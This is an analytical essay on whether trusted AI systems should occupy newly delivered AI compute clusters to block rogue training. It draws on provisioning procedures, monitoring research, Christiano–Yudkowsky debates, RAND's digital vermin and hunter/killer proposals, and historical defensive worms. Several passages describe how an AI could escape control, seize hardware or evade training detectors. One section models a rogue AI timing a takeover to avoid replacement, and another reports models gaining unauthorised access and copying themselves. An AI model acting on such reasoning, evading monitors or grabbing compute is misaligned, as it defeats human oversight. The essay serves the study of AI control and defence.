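# Should trusted AI systems occupy new computing hardware in advance to block rogue training?

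## What it would mean for a trusted AI to occupy new hardware

Racks of NVIDIA's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, were already running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle in July 2026, as Mitchell reported in *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (2026). The British firm Nscale has also switched on its first ones, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale marks launch of first servers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system*. When a company receives a new cluster of AI chips, its engineers choose what to run first, which at present is installation software and then a test job. Some people who study AI takeover, the possibility that AI systems seize power from humans, have suggested that the first thing to run should instead be an AI system that its operators consider safe, which would occupy the machine from power-on so that a dangerous system could not use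 it.

Compute means the chips, memory and networks that train and run AI systems. Training changes a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Inference is running the finished model. People who want to restrain dangerous AI focus on compute because chips are physical objects that a government or company can control directly, unlike algorithms and data. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes this argument at length.

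A trusted AI is a system that its operators have judged, perhaps wrongly, to be safe to rely on. Standing occupation means that such a system holds hardware continuously from first power-on, whether or not an attack is under way. One purpose is to prevent rogue training, which is the unauthorised training of a dangerous model, whether started by people or an AI system. The other is to keep machines away from a rogue AI, a system acting outside human control and against the intentions of its developers or users. This definition of a rogue AI follows *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the policy institute RAND. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the narrower wording of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which counts only cases where nobody controls the system and regaining control is extremely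 costly or impossible. The wider definition fits this subject better because the purpose of occupying hardware early is to act while control is still easy to regain.

### Where the idea comes from

Nobody has published standing occupation as one worked-out plan. It exists in pieces, most of them written for some other purpose.

In online debate about AI takeover, some argue that well-behaved AI systems should use up the easy resources, or "free energy", before a misaligned system can reach them. Vermeer sketches "digital vermin", self-copying programs that would compete with a rogue AI for processing time, but only after the rogue AI had appeared. Gruetzemacher lists denying compute among emergency measures, also for an incident already in progress. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) does recommend preparing in advance, with dedicated teams and prepositioned resources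 in case a malicious AI falls outside human control. *To defend against malicious AI* (2025), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, calls for investment in defensive AI that recognises and stops threats across digital infrastructure. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) designs a chip that will not work without a valid licence, a safeguard that involves no AI.

The nearest thing to a full proposal is *Trustworthy Computing*, posted to the discussion forum LessWrong in April 2018. It describes a group of AI systems that have agreed not to improve themselves as fast as they can, and four kinds of program that enforce the agreement. A Gateway controls which programs may run on the machines under it. A Watcher looks for AI activity on machines outside the Gateway's control. Each Monitor reads the inner workings of one AI and checks that it complies. If an AI breaks the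 agreement, the Gateway diverts computing power to a Sheriff, which investigates and, once the group approves its plan, deals with the defector. A companion post, *Environments for killing AIs* (2013), which appeared in March 2018 but describes the internet of 2013, estimates that the scheme has to cover about a million "serious" sites, counting the networked computers of an office or campus as one site.

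Both posts start from machines already in use, whose owners rent out spare capacity. Neither discusses the point when new hardware is delivered, which is when an occupier would have the least competition.

### From the factory to the first job

Provisioning is the series of steps that takes a new machine from delivery to its first workload. NVIDIA's published procedure for the GB200 and GB300 racks, the generation before Vera Rubin, gives a fair idea of where in the process a guard could start occupying a machine.

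Occupying new hardware would begin in the factory, where the manufacturer loads firmware, the low-level software that runs before any operating system. The manufacturer also fits a root of trust, the component and secret key on which every later check of the machine depends. A trusted AI guarding the machine at this level would sit beneath all its other software. Only the manufacturer, or someone able to compel the manufacturer, could install it.

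The rack is then shipped, and tampering on the way would leave an intruder in the firmware, below any trusted AI that arrived afterwards. In *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (2022), a guide for the US standards agency NIST, Boyens, Diamond and colleagues found that buyers typically accept a delivered device without any technical check that nobody has altered it. They demonstrate a remedy in which the vendor stores a verifiable record of the parts inside the device, and the customer compares that record with what is actually there.

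On site, engineers check the contents of the racks against an inventory file from the factory. NVIDIA's *Deployment Summary Validation Checklist* lists 18 compute trays, 9 switch trays and 8 power shelves for each rack. The engineers then install management software on a server called the head node and connect it to a separate management network. The head node uses that network to reach a small controller in every machine, which can turn the power on or off regardless of what the main processor is doing. Anyone who controls the management network can therefore remove any AI occupying the machines, including a trusted one.

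A trusted AI could occupy a new machine as early as its first boot. NVIDIA's *Initial Cluster Setup* tells engineers to configure the machines to boot over the network by default. A new machine then loads its operating system from a provisioning server, so whoever runs that server chooses the machine's first software. The engineers bring up one test machine and read its logs before moving on to the rest. They then update the firmware in a fixed order, with a full power cycle after the management controllers and another after the compute trays. A program that ran only in a tray's memory would not survive those restarts. To stay, it would have to be part of the software image that the provisioning server distributes.

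A trusted AI could also control network access. Large training runs spread their work over many chips and need fast links between them, so controlling those links could limit a captured machine to what it can do alone.

The last step is to set up the job scheduler, the program that assigns work to machines. NVIDIA requires each rack to have one, either Slurm or Kubernetes. Slurm runs a central controller on the head node and a small helper program on every compute machine. Once these are working, Slurm lists the machines as idle, the engineers submit a test job, and the cluster is ready for use. A guard built into the scheduler would handle every job that users submit through it, but an administrator could bypass it by loading a different image from the head node. A guard at a lower layer is generally harder to bypass, but fewer people are able to install it there.

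### Filling, gatekeeping and monitoring

"Occupation" is a loose word, and it covers three quite different things that software could do once it was on the machine.

Filling means using up the processing time or memory so that nothing else can run. It blocks any new program that needs a large share of the machine, including any serious training run. An administrator can undo it in seconds by stopping the filling program, and a scheduler that lets important jobs displace unimportant ones will displace the filler too. Filling also blocks the owner's work. Companies buy racks of this kind to do useful work, so in practice a filler would have to run between paying jobs or do something useful itself. Filling a chip doesn't require an AI, since a short program that multiplies large tables of numbers in an endless loop would do it.

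Gatekeeping means deciding which workloads may start. Every cluster with a scheduler already has a permissive gate, which typically checks who submitted a job and how many chips it requests, but not what the job is for. A stricter gate would stop unapproved work while letting the owner's work through, so it is much more practical than filling. It would still pass a job with a false description, or an approved program that fetched something else after it had started. It would also have no effect on machines that are not behind it. *Trustworthy Computing* sets a very high bar for coverage, the share of usable compute that the guard controls. It argues that if an AI found a way to use its machines a thousand times more efficiently, the others could not count on bringing it down, even if they lent 90% of their own resources to the effort, unless the Gateway controlled all the machines the AI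 ran on or at least some that it could not do without.

Gatekeeping doesn't need an AI either. The same post calls its Gateway "mechanistic" and says that granting or withholding access keys doesn't require high abilities. In Petrie's chip, thousands of small circuits each use cryptography to check for a valid licence. An AI could add judgement in doubtful cases by reading a job's code and assessing whether its stated purpose is the real one.

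Resident monitoring means watching workloads as they run, with the power to report or stop them. It doesn't prevent a rogue workload from starting, so its value depends on how quickly it detects a problem and who responds. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service is a mild version that is already available. A small program on each machine sends back readings on power, temperature and errors, along with attestation, a signed report from the hardware stating which software it has loaded. NVIDIA describes the program as read-only, so it can raise an alarm but cannot stop a job. Customers choose whether to install it, and NVIDIA says its chips contain no kill switches or tracking hardware.

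A monitor can be very simple if it only has to detect whether a chip is training something. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine readings a second apart, among them power draw, temperature and memory use, and fed them to a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines the votes of many decision trees. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine models of NVIDIA chip. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads, so if a more capable monitor can help, it is probably with those.

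The case for using an AI is much stronger when the system being monitored is a capable AI. The Monitors in *Trustworthy Computing* have to understand another system's code and keep up as it rewrites itself, and the Watcher would be a full AI. But trust is also hardest to justify in this case. *Environments for killing AIs* raises the question of how anyone could rely on a Monitor that may need to be more powerful than the systems it guards.

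### Secret trainers, insiders and escaped systems

Whether occupying new hardware helps depends on the adversary, and discussions of "rogue AI and compute" tend to conflate three adversaries that have little in common.

The first case is a company or state that trains a dangerous model in secret. If it rents its machines, the cloud provider controls the layers underneath and can run a gate or a monitor there. If it owns them, it controls all the software and will decline to install a trusted AI. Owners can also spread a training run over many small sites to avoid regulators' notice. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) rates chip tracking, whistleblower programmes, limits on the memory and computing power of unregistered hardware, and ordinary intelligence and police work as the most effective responses to that tactic. It finds bandwidth caps and internet traffic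 monitoring too easy to evade. None of the measures it favours involves a trusted AI occupying the hardware. Occupation could work against an owner only if someone further up the supply chain imposed it.

Chip tracking does not help when an AI starts its own training run inside a company, because the chips are where they should be, the owner is honest, and the job may arrive under valid credentials. Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a framework for this general kind of problem that borrows from the methods companies use against malicious employees. Gatekeeping and monitoring suit this case because the owner wants them and already controls the head node. Filling the machines does not, because the owner needs them for legitimate training. The monitor also has to tell authorised training from unauthorised, since one that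 flagged all training would raise constant false alarms. New hardware is especially vulnerable because an AI agent with access to the head node could load its own image onto machines that had not yet joined the scheduler, and only a gate at first boot would catch it.

An escaped AI may use hardware only to run itself (inference), which a detector tuned to training would miss. There is partial evidence that this could happen. *AI models are escaping their cages*, an article from the office of US congressman Rep. Lieu, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems in 2026. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports a test by the research group Palisade in which some models copied themselves to another computer, though they were following instructions and the researchers had set up the network for the purpose.

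Coverage matters most against an escaped system, because it can try other machines if it finds a rack occupied. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes an optimistic scenario in which a rogue AI is confined to a few data centres and the authorities locate the machines and switch them off. The paper expects shutdown to be much harder once the system has spread to personal computers. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it, which is the main reason to have a trusted AI on the machines beforehand.

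## The argument for getting there first, and the replies

Putting a trusted AI on new machines before an emergency makes sense only if a rogue AI would need those machines and could not easily find others. The usual argument for acting early comes from Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had just published a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone.

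Christiano wrote that aligned AI systems could shorten the dangerous period by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and consuming the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. Here, "free energy" means money, jobs, machines and influence that are available to whoever takes them first.

In the discussion under the post, he suggested, for example, that aligned systems could take the jobs that unaligned ones would have done, improve the technology of armies and police so that a misaligned AI had no great advantage over them, and make computers very hard to hack. If better defences were not enough to prevent hacking, his worst case was a world in which an aligned AI quickly compromises any vulnerable machine. That is close to standing occupation, except that the AI would be taking over other people's machines without their permission.

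By his own account Christiano stated most of his disagreements without argument. Laid out in order, the reasoning about free energy has five premises:

1. A newly rogue AI is too weak to win at once, so it has to gather money, computers and influence first.
2. It would gather them mainly from easy sources, such as badly secured machines and work that nobody else is doing.
3. By then, people will have other AI systems of similar ability that really are aligned.
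4. People will let those systems take or secure the easy resources.
5. What remains will be too little, or too slow to gather, for explosive growth.

If all five hold, the risk falls a great deal without any single dramatic step, which is the conclusion Christiano wanted.

The argument is stronger for money than for computers. When a trader buys a mispriced share, the price moves and the opportunity is gone. But a chip remains available after someone uses it. A trusted AI could keep a rack busy all year, and an intruder who gained control of it on the last day could still use it. So "consuming" compute has to mean making it hard to capture, and merely keeping the chips busy does little to achieve that.

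The argument also applies only if its first premise holds, that the rogue system starts out weak. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that humanity would have very little chance of keeping control if incredibly powerful unaligned systems were already running on a server farm somewhere. If a company secretly trained a dangerous model on its own chips, the model might never need to look for other hardware.

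Some commenters doubted the third premise, that aligned systems of similar ability will exist in time. One of them, replying under *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, expected the danger to come from brain-like, goal-directed learning systems rather than from language models. The commenter thought this approach might produce an AI that could destroy the world within a couple of years of attracting much of the field's investment, and possibly immediately. Another commenter pointed out that Christiano also expected fast change, over years or even months, once AI had a large impact. The disagreement was about how much useful AI would arrive before the dangerous kind. Guarding hardware depends on this less than the rest of the programme does, because a system that controls access to hardware does not have to be as capable as the AI it keeps out.

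Christiano's premise also requires systems that are aligned, and a trusted AI may not be. If its operators have misjudged it, the owner will have helped a rogue AI get the machines first.

### Whether people would allow it

One commenter challenged the fourth premise, that people will let aligned systems take the resources. Humans might withhold some powers even from an AI they believed to be aligned, while an out-of-control AI would not wait for permission to use them. The commenter's examples were securing the humans' own nuclear weapons, hacking an enemy's, repeatedly improving itself, and launching self-copying space probes that nobody could call back.

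*What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) also lists lack of trust among the reasons why good AGIs (artificial general intelligences, roughly systems with human-level ability in every area) would often fail to stop bad ones. The other reasons are that attack can be easier than defence, that defenders have limited resources, and that someone has to prevent bad AGIs from arising. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems, and suggests that the only feasible path may involve extreme measures: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, building a defence system on a massive scale, or relying on friendly AGIs that are "non-corrigible", meaning they do not accept correction or shutdown by humans.

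A defender of standing occupation can answer that guarding a rack takes much less trust than guarding missiles. The owner can confine the guard to one cluster, allow it only to refuse jobs, and keep the power to remove it through the management network. This is a fair answer, but each limit also weakens the guard. For example, an intruder with the owner's credentials could remove it as quickly as the owner could. A non-corrigible guard, which nobody could switch off, would not have that weakness, but an owner who hesitates to let an AI control the first boot is unlikely to accept one.

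The same commenter doubted that people would break laws, violate other countries' borders or pay large costs immediately for an uncertain benefit. The example was "grey goo", runaway nanomachines that copy themselves. Suppose the only workable defence were a swarm of protective nanobots that spread through the biosphere, harming wildlife and crossing national boundaries. The commenter was sceptical that anyone would release it. They also found it hard to imagine people using, or even looking for, a trick that melted every unapproved GPU on the planet. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most AI work.)

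The legal part of this objection matters a great deal in Christiano's worst case, because breaking into a stranger's computer is a crime in most countries even when the intruder means well. It hardly matters to a company guarding its own racks, because the company needs no foreign government's consent. The part about costs does apply to the company, which would face slower set-up and lost capacity from the first day. Most of the benefit would go to other people, because a rogue AI that captured the cluster would threaten everyone. Companies tend to underspend on that kind of protection unless a regulator or an insurer requires it, and a regulator would have to win the political argument that voluntary occupation was supposed to avoid.

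A third group of examples concerned goals that no human shares. If a rogue AI set out to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, no friendly system would already have done it, because none would want to. Attack and defence are then different tasks. Destroying a power grid may be much easier than protecting one, or much harder, and a rogue AI would choose whichever target most favoured the attacker. This undermines the fifth premise, that what remains will be too little. The objection is probably weakest for compute, since rogue and friendly systems want chips for much the same reasons, but securing the chips would not stop an attack that needs only a few of them.

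### Weak points and fragile economies

Another commenter supported the general programme, arguing that an efficient stock market leaves less money for an unaligned AI to make and that good security leaves it fewer computers to steal, but had three worries.

An intelligent attacker chooses the easiest way in, so defenders have to do a lot of work for each bit of extra safety. Suppose an intruder can capture a cluster by stealing an administrator's password, which takes 10 units of effort, by subverting the boot server, which takes 30, or by tampering with firmware, which takes 100. A trusted AI that takes over the first boot might raise the effort needed to subvert the boot server from 30 to 300. The cluster would be exactly as easy to capture as before, because stealing the password would still take 10.

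This is a serious objection to the fifth premise, but there are answers. Trusted AI systems can attack their own side's machines, find the easiest way in, close it and move on to the next. Christiano's argument also only requires the leftover resources to be scarce enough that a rogue AI grows slowly and people have time to notice. Whether a partial guard achieves that depends on how much compute the rogue AI needs and how much is left unguarded.

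The commenter next worried that existing defences reflect what existing enemies want. Great powers have prepared for spies because they spy on one another, but they may not have prepared for a plague that kills everyone, since none of them wants to release one. AI may also open up other kinds of attack that nobody has had a motive to try. Computer owners are slightly better prepared for the theft of processing time, because criminals already hijack machines to mine cryptocurrency, though those criminals have no particular reason to want a whole training cluster.

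Finally, a more sophisticated economy may be more fragile. Businesses often become sophisticated by pursuing higher returns in peacetime, using methods that can leave them less able to survive a disruption. This would be a problem even if all five premises were true, because a society with no free energy left might be easier to break. Standing occupation could make it worse. If every new rack needed approval from the same guard before doing any work, one fault in the guard would stop them all. Several independent guards would help, but they would also mean more software to maintain and more places where flaws could go unnoticed.

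### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky did not think gradual measures of this kind could work, because GPUs are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps improving. Two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, he wrote, five others will have it too. Holding back would only delay the outcome, and if the leader builds a system that is safe because it is weak, somebody else will build a strong one. He concluded that the leader has to use its AI for a "pivotal act", one drastic step that prevents anyone else from building an unaligned AI that destroys the world.

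His example was to "burn all GPUs", using nanomachines to hunt them down. He said that he did not advocate this and that it slightly overstated the power required. He chose it because all the pivotal acts he knew of were too far outside respectable opinion to propose. He also argued that there are no weak pivotal acts, because stopping every other project takes an AI powerful enough to be dangerous.

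Christiano called the whole notion misguided. In many of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI lab gains overwhelming hard power and uses it for something fairly limited, such as restricting access to powerful computers. Christiano objected that the same power would let the lab dictate a new world order, and that existing states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. He thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how strongly governments would respond. He conceded that ordinary political influence might well fail to get computers restricted, but he still rated its chances much higher than Yudkowsky rated humanity's overall chances of survival.

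Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, had objected in April 2022 even to planning such an intervention. He argued that a company that plans to shut down its competitors by force gives them a reason to fear it and race against it, and makes cooperation on safety harder. He agreed that someone may have to restrain dangerous projects, but he didn't think it followed that one AI developer should do it alone, when governments and other outside institutions could enforce limits on hardware with far more legitimacy.

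Standing occupation can fall on either side of this dispute, depending on who installs the guard and on how many machines. A company that installs one on its own racks is practising ordinary security, much like installing antivirus software. A cloud provider that requires customers to accept the guard when they rent its machines is still following normal commercial practice, since they can go elsewhere.

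The chip manufacturer is a harder case. Suppose the dominant manufacturer built a guard into the firmware of every chip it sold. Buyers could not remove the guard, and it would refuse any large training run the manufacturer had not approved. Nobody would have hacked anything, and every buyer would have agreed to the terms. Yet one company would decide who could train a large model on new hardware, which is most of what burning the GPUs was meant to achieve. The guard would be less destructive, because the chips could still do useful work, and the company could reverse it. This makes it more tempting than the nanomachines, but it would still give a great deal of power to whoever holds the approval key.

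In these cases, a guard counts as security rather than a pivotal act if people outside the arrangement can still refuse it. An owner guarding its own machines leaves everyone else that choice. A guard that works only because nobody can refuse it is a pivotal act, even if it arrives in a routine firmware update. A law requiring the same guard would be just as hard for an individual company to refuse, but a legislature would have passed it and could repeal it. Critch's objection is to a developer acting alone, so it would not apply to such a law.

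By this test, Christiano's worst case is in tension with the rest of his view. No single compromised machine would be pivotal, but if aligned systems compromised every vulnerable computer in the world, whoever directed them would have something close to the hard power he warns about, and states would probably react as he predicts. A commenter made a similar point about free energy in general, that the only way to use up some of it may look a lot like a pivotal act. The commenter suggested that this may be the main disagreement between people who favour pivotal acts and people who favour gradual risk reduction.

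Yudkowsky's claim that weak pivotal acts do not exist can also be used against standing occupation. Occupying only the hardware of willing owners won't stop the unwilling ones, and an act that covered everyone's hardware would no longer be weak. This is a good objection if the aim is to stop every dangerous project in the world, but it has less force if the aim is to stop an AI agent inside a company from starting its own training run, because the company is willing and owns the machines.

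### Copying the attacker's strategy

The free-energy argument builds on an older idea of Christiano's, the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that would gain them similar "flexible influence". Flexible influence means money, machines, knowledge and other things that are useful for almost any goal, so people can acquire it before deciding what they ultimately want. The name comes from game theory, where one can sometimes prove that the second player has no guaranteed way to win, because the first player could have used the same strategy.

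Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and humans with aligned AI control the other 99%. The human share then amounts to 99 blocks, each the same size as the AI's. If every block can do whatever the AI can do, all 100 have the same prospects, and each can be expected to end up with about 1% of the future, which leaves humans with about 99%. Humans might do better still by working together to shut the unaligned AI down. Copying the AI may therefore not be their best plan, but a plan at least as good as the AI's must exist.

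Christiano offered this as an assumption to reason from, and discussed ten ways it could fail besides a failure to solve alignment. One is that the AI could threaten to kill humans, who may have no equivalent threat. Humans need food and breathable air and an AI doesn't, so wars, pandemics and famines hurt humans much more.

The arithmetic also works only if the defender can do everything the attacker can do, or has an equally good substitute. An escaped AI looking for compute could rent it, steal it, trick someone into handing it over, or blackmail an administrator. A law-abiding defender can only rent it. This doesn't matter if renting is the easiest way to get a large cluster, but if stealing is easier, the attacker has an advantage that the defender can't copy, however clever it is.

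Lawful owners also have advantages over a rogue AI, which the commenters mostly passed over. An owner can walk into the data centre and pull out a cable, call the police, get a court order, or ask the manufacturer to sign new firmware. A rogue AI can do these things only by deceiving someone. These options are very useful for defending hardware, because it sits in a known building and draws power that someone has to pay for. They are also a reason to doubt that the best defence imitates the attacker.

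Another weakness is that an unaligned AI may hide its existence. The people holding 99% of the resources then don't know they have an opponent, so they have no strategy to steal. This is one of the better arguments for standing occupation, because trusted systems already on the hardware work the same way whether or not anyone has noticed an attack.

A critic of the assumption objected that an AI that respects its user's instructions will also respect the user's mistakes, which an unaligned AI will exploit, and that humans may not understand a complex strategy well enough to adopt it. Christiano replied that he had in mind instructions like "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it", which leave the AI free to use everything it knows about which resources matter. An AI guarding a busy cluster would face the critic's problem whenever an engineer with a deadline told it to let an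 unchecked job through. If it obeyed, an intruder would only have to fool the engineer, but if it refused, the company would have a security program that overrules its staff.

### Whether being first helps

Defenders seem to have their clearest head start with new hardware. A rogue AI on the internet can't affect a machine that is still in its crate, while defenders know when the machine will arrive, have physical access to it before anyone else, and choose what it loads first.

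But arriving first does little by itself, since an intruder who takes over the head node months later can remove whatever was there before. The head start helps only if the defender uses it to take steps that are hard to undo, such as recording what hardware is in the rack, fixing the keys that determine which software the machine accepts, and preventing anyone else from using network boot.

The defender then has to put the machine to work. A company buys a cluster to run code that its staff or customers write, and each of those users is a possible way in. Those users also need most of the capacity, so the guard gets whatever is left, while the attacker has no customers to serve. Errors also do more harm to the defender than to the attacker. If users submit 10,000 jobs a day and the guard wrongly stops 1% of them, 100 people complain every day and the owner will soon loosen the rules. An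 intruder whose job the guard rejects can often try again.

Moving first can also change what the other side does. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that an AI that wants to survive, and expects its developers to shut it down or delete it, has reason to attempt a takeover even if it is unlikely to succeed. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord's point that a model that knows its replacement is months away may have to go rogue as soon as it has any chance of success. Other systems might strike early because they are overconfident or want something much smaller than control of the world.

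Suppose the AI regards replacement as no better than a failed attempt. Let *p* be its chance of success if it acts now, *s* the chance that it is still running in a year, and *q* its chance of success then if it is. It does better to act now whenever *p* is greater than *s* × *q*. If *p* is 2%, *q* is 30% and *s* is 5%, waiting gives it a 1.5% chance of success, so it should act now. A guard on the newest clusters that cut *p* to 1% would make waiting the better choice. But if the AI also learned that the guard would soon cover most other machines, cutting *q* to 10%, waiting would give it only a 0.5% chance, and it should again act now.

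So a slow, well-publicised rollout could prompt an earlier attack. That may be acceptable, because in this example the early attempt fails 99 times in 100, and a failed attempt would give people the kind of convincing evidence of danger that Christiano hoped aligned systems would provide. But the guard has to be ready for an attack during installation, when many machines don't have it yet and engineers are still finding out which legitimate jobs it breaks.

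## Software that takes over machines to keep a rival out

Owners can install defences on their own hardware, but an AI that had escaped onto the internet could run on machines belonging to thousands of people who never agreed to any defence. In a RAND paper, Vermeer considers using software to combat such an AI. He assumes that it has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent and catastrophic danger. He looks only at responses with global reach that the United States could carry out alone at short notice, which rules out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre.

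Two of his options are crude: shutting down the internet, and exploding nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. The third is "tool AI", his term for narrow models with little or no ability to act on their own initiative. Some of these tools would use up the computing resources the rogue AI needs, and others would remove the rogue AI itself.

### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

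Vermeer credits the idea of digital vermin to a RAND colleague, Edward Geist, who had imagined digital organisms escaping from a simulation into real computers. The vermin would copy themselves, without the owners' consent, onto any machine the rogue AI might use and fill its processing time with useless calculations. Vermeer compares this to introducing an invasive pest into an ecosystem. The vermin also resemble the programs criminals use to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers, except that their calculations would earn nothing.

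The vermin would have to break into new systems and keep running there. Vermeer thinks this is realistic, because a world with such a rogue AI would presumably already have software capable of it. The vermin would also have to modify themselves enough to settle in unfamiliar environments and compete with the rogue AI. He is much less sure of this, since a sufficiently capable opponent might wipe them out however quickly they adapted. The plan also assumes that the rogue AI has not already secured its machines against them.

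Ideally the vermin would have a kill switch, so that people could stop or remove them after the crisis. Vermeer treats the switch as optional, because stopping the rogue AI might matter much more than recovering afterwards, and because the rogue AI might discover the switch and use it against the vermin. Without a switch, though, people would have no reliable way to recall the self-modifying program they had released.

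Hunter/killer AI would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It needs the same ability to break in, and must be able to disrupt, contain or eradicate an adaptable opponent that may have a lot of computing power. It must also stay under human control or be aligned with humans. Vermeer suspects no system could be both strong enough and controlled enough. A hunter that waits for approval, or has a second AI restricting what it does, may lose to an opponent with no such limits. But a hunter with the same independence as the rogue AI could become another rogue AI.

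He does see one advantage for the hunter, which could have whole data centres to itself while the rogue AI might have to gather computing power from scattered, defended devices. If capability depends mainly on compute, this might outweigh the disadvantage of having to keep the hunter under control. The hunter loses this advantage if the rogue AI has already captured the data centres, so the best argument for hunter/killer AI also supports guarding large clusters beforehand.

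Vermeer concludes that tool AI looks more likely to work than his other options, but that it is highly speculative and has its own risks. The comparison is weak support for tool AI, because the other options have serious problems. He roughly estimates that covering a tenth of the Earth's land with a strong enough electromagnetic pulse would take about 150 nuclear detonations, which other nuclear powers could mistake for a first strike. Shutting down the internet would at best contain the rogue AI, and would disrupt the systems people need to fight it.

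Nobody is known to have built either tool, but for more than fifty years people have been releasing self-spreading software with good intentions, or claiming to have them.

### A hundred dead machines at Xerox

The earliest hunter/killer program was probably Reaper, from the early days of the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. A demonstration program called Creeper moved from one computer to another, and a later version also made copies of itself. Reaper moved through the network looking for those copies and logged them out. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) mentions Reaper in a short history of such software, but is mostly about Shoch and Hupp's own experiments at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto.

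A worm is a program that copies itself across a network. Shoch and Hupp's worms ran on more than 100 Alto computers, many of which were idle at night. A worm checked whether a machine was free and, if it was, sent it a request to restart with a copy of the worm. It could not take over a busy machine, because the Alto's design did not let one computer force another to restart. To reassure their colleagues, Shoch and Hupp also left out the code needed to write to a local disk.

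Their simplest worm did nothing except keep itself running, which makes it a close precedent for digital vermin. Anyone could reclaim a machine by restarting it, and the worm would then look for another.

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running. By morning dozens of computers had crashed, and whenever someone restarted one, the worm took it over and crashed it again. Some of the machines were in locked rooms. The researchers suspected that a copy of the worm had become corrupted as it moved between computers. They had built in an emergency stop, a message that made every copy halt, and it worked. But about 100 crashed machines remained around the building, and nobody could restart a crashed Alto over the network.

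They later wrote a monitoring program that could shrink or shut down a worm that grew too large. After the test period the worms ran without trouble, and one lasted more than a month. The experiment needed a kill switch even though conditions were very favourable, with one type of computer in one organisation, cooperative users and no rival program.

Shoch and Hupp also identified a form of runaway growth that could affect Vermeer's plan. If a worm is meant to occupy two machines and the cable between them is disconnected, each half loses contact with the other and starts a replacement on another machine. When the cable is reconnected, the worm occupies four machines. Vermeer suggests that governments could combine his options by releasing tool AI first and then shutting down parts of the internet. The shutdown would split the network, so any vermin that depended on messages to limit their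 numbers could grow in the same way. It might also prevent a stop command from reaching them.

### Welchia against Blaster

On 11 August 2003 a worm called Blaster began spreading through a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and within a week it had infected more than 100,000 computers. Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw almost four weeks earlier, but many owners had not installed it. On 18 August another worm, Welchia, also known as Nachi, began infecting computers through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster and tried to download and install Microsoft's patch.

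Welchia spread very widely. In *Addressing the Threat of Internet Worms*, the network researcher Paxson (2005) reported that most apparent Blaster infections were really Welchia. By that measure, Welchia is the clearest historical success for software that displaces a rival, although Microsoft said that it sometimes failed to install the patch.

Welchia was also worse for some networks than Blaster, the worm it replaced. Weaver and Ellis (2006), in *White Worms Don't Work*, explain that Blaster searched for new victims slowly, whereas Welchia sent so many probes that it congested local networks. Welchia disrupted the intranet of the US Navy and Marine Corps, and in September the State Department shut down its network for nine hours to deal with it. Weaver and Ellis also doubt that Welchia was well meant, because it left a back door in the computers it had "repaired". Criminals often patch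 a machine after breaking in, just to stop other criminals from taking it.

Welchia survived ordinary restarts, but its author had programmed it to delete itself from the start of 2004. Van Dussen (2004) estimated in *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath*, a message to other network operators that January, that people had cleaned only 20–30% of the infected machines by then. The worm apparently deleted itself from most of the rest when they restarted in the new year, and traffic returned to normal. This is one operator's estimate, but it suggests that the expiry date cleaned more machines than four months of human effort had.

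Where the patch had installed properly, it kept protecting the computer after Welchia was gone. But Blaster survived. During two months beginning in August 2004, researchers saw more than 200,000 internet addresses still sending its probes. Address counts can exaggerate the number of machines, so the researchers also grouped neighbouring addresses into small networks. Of the networks with infections in 2004, 73% had not appeared in the data from the original outbreak. As owners cleaned or retired their old machines, the worm infected new ones, which a single sweep by a defensive worm could not have protected.

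An occupier that leaves without repairing anything achieves even less. Paxson describes how Code Red 2, also a malicious worm, displaced the original Code Red in August 2001. Code Red 2 stopped on 1 October, as programmed, and the original then came back. The original had survived partly because some infected computers had the wrong date and missed its monthly shutdown.

### The arithmetic of a late start

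The Welchia worm appeared a week after its rival, Blaster, but still displaced much of it, because on many machines Blaster had left open the security hole it used to get in. A more careful attacker closes that hole. Weaver and Ellis therefore conclude that a defensive worm cannot reliably displace an established one unless it has another way in, the attacker has made a mistake, or the attacker doesn't mind losing the machine. Otherwise, the defensive worm has to reach machines before the attacker's worm does.

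They simulated this race with 300,000 vulnerable computers and two equally fast worms. When the defensive worm started after the malicious one had infected just 0.01% of the computers, it saved fewer than 3% of them in the median of 100 runs. When it started after 0.1% or more were infected, it made almost no difference. Even a defensive worm released at the same moment as the malicious one would save only half of them on average.

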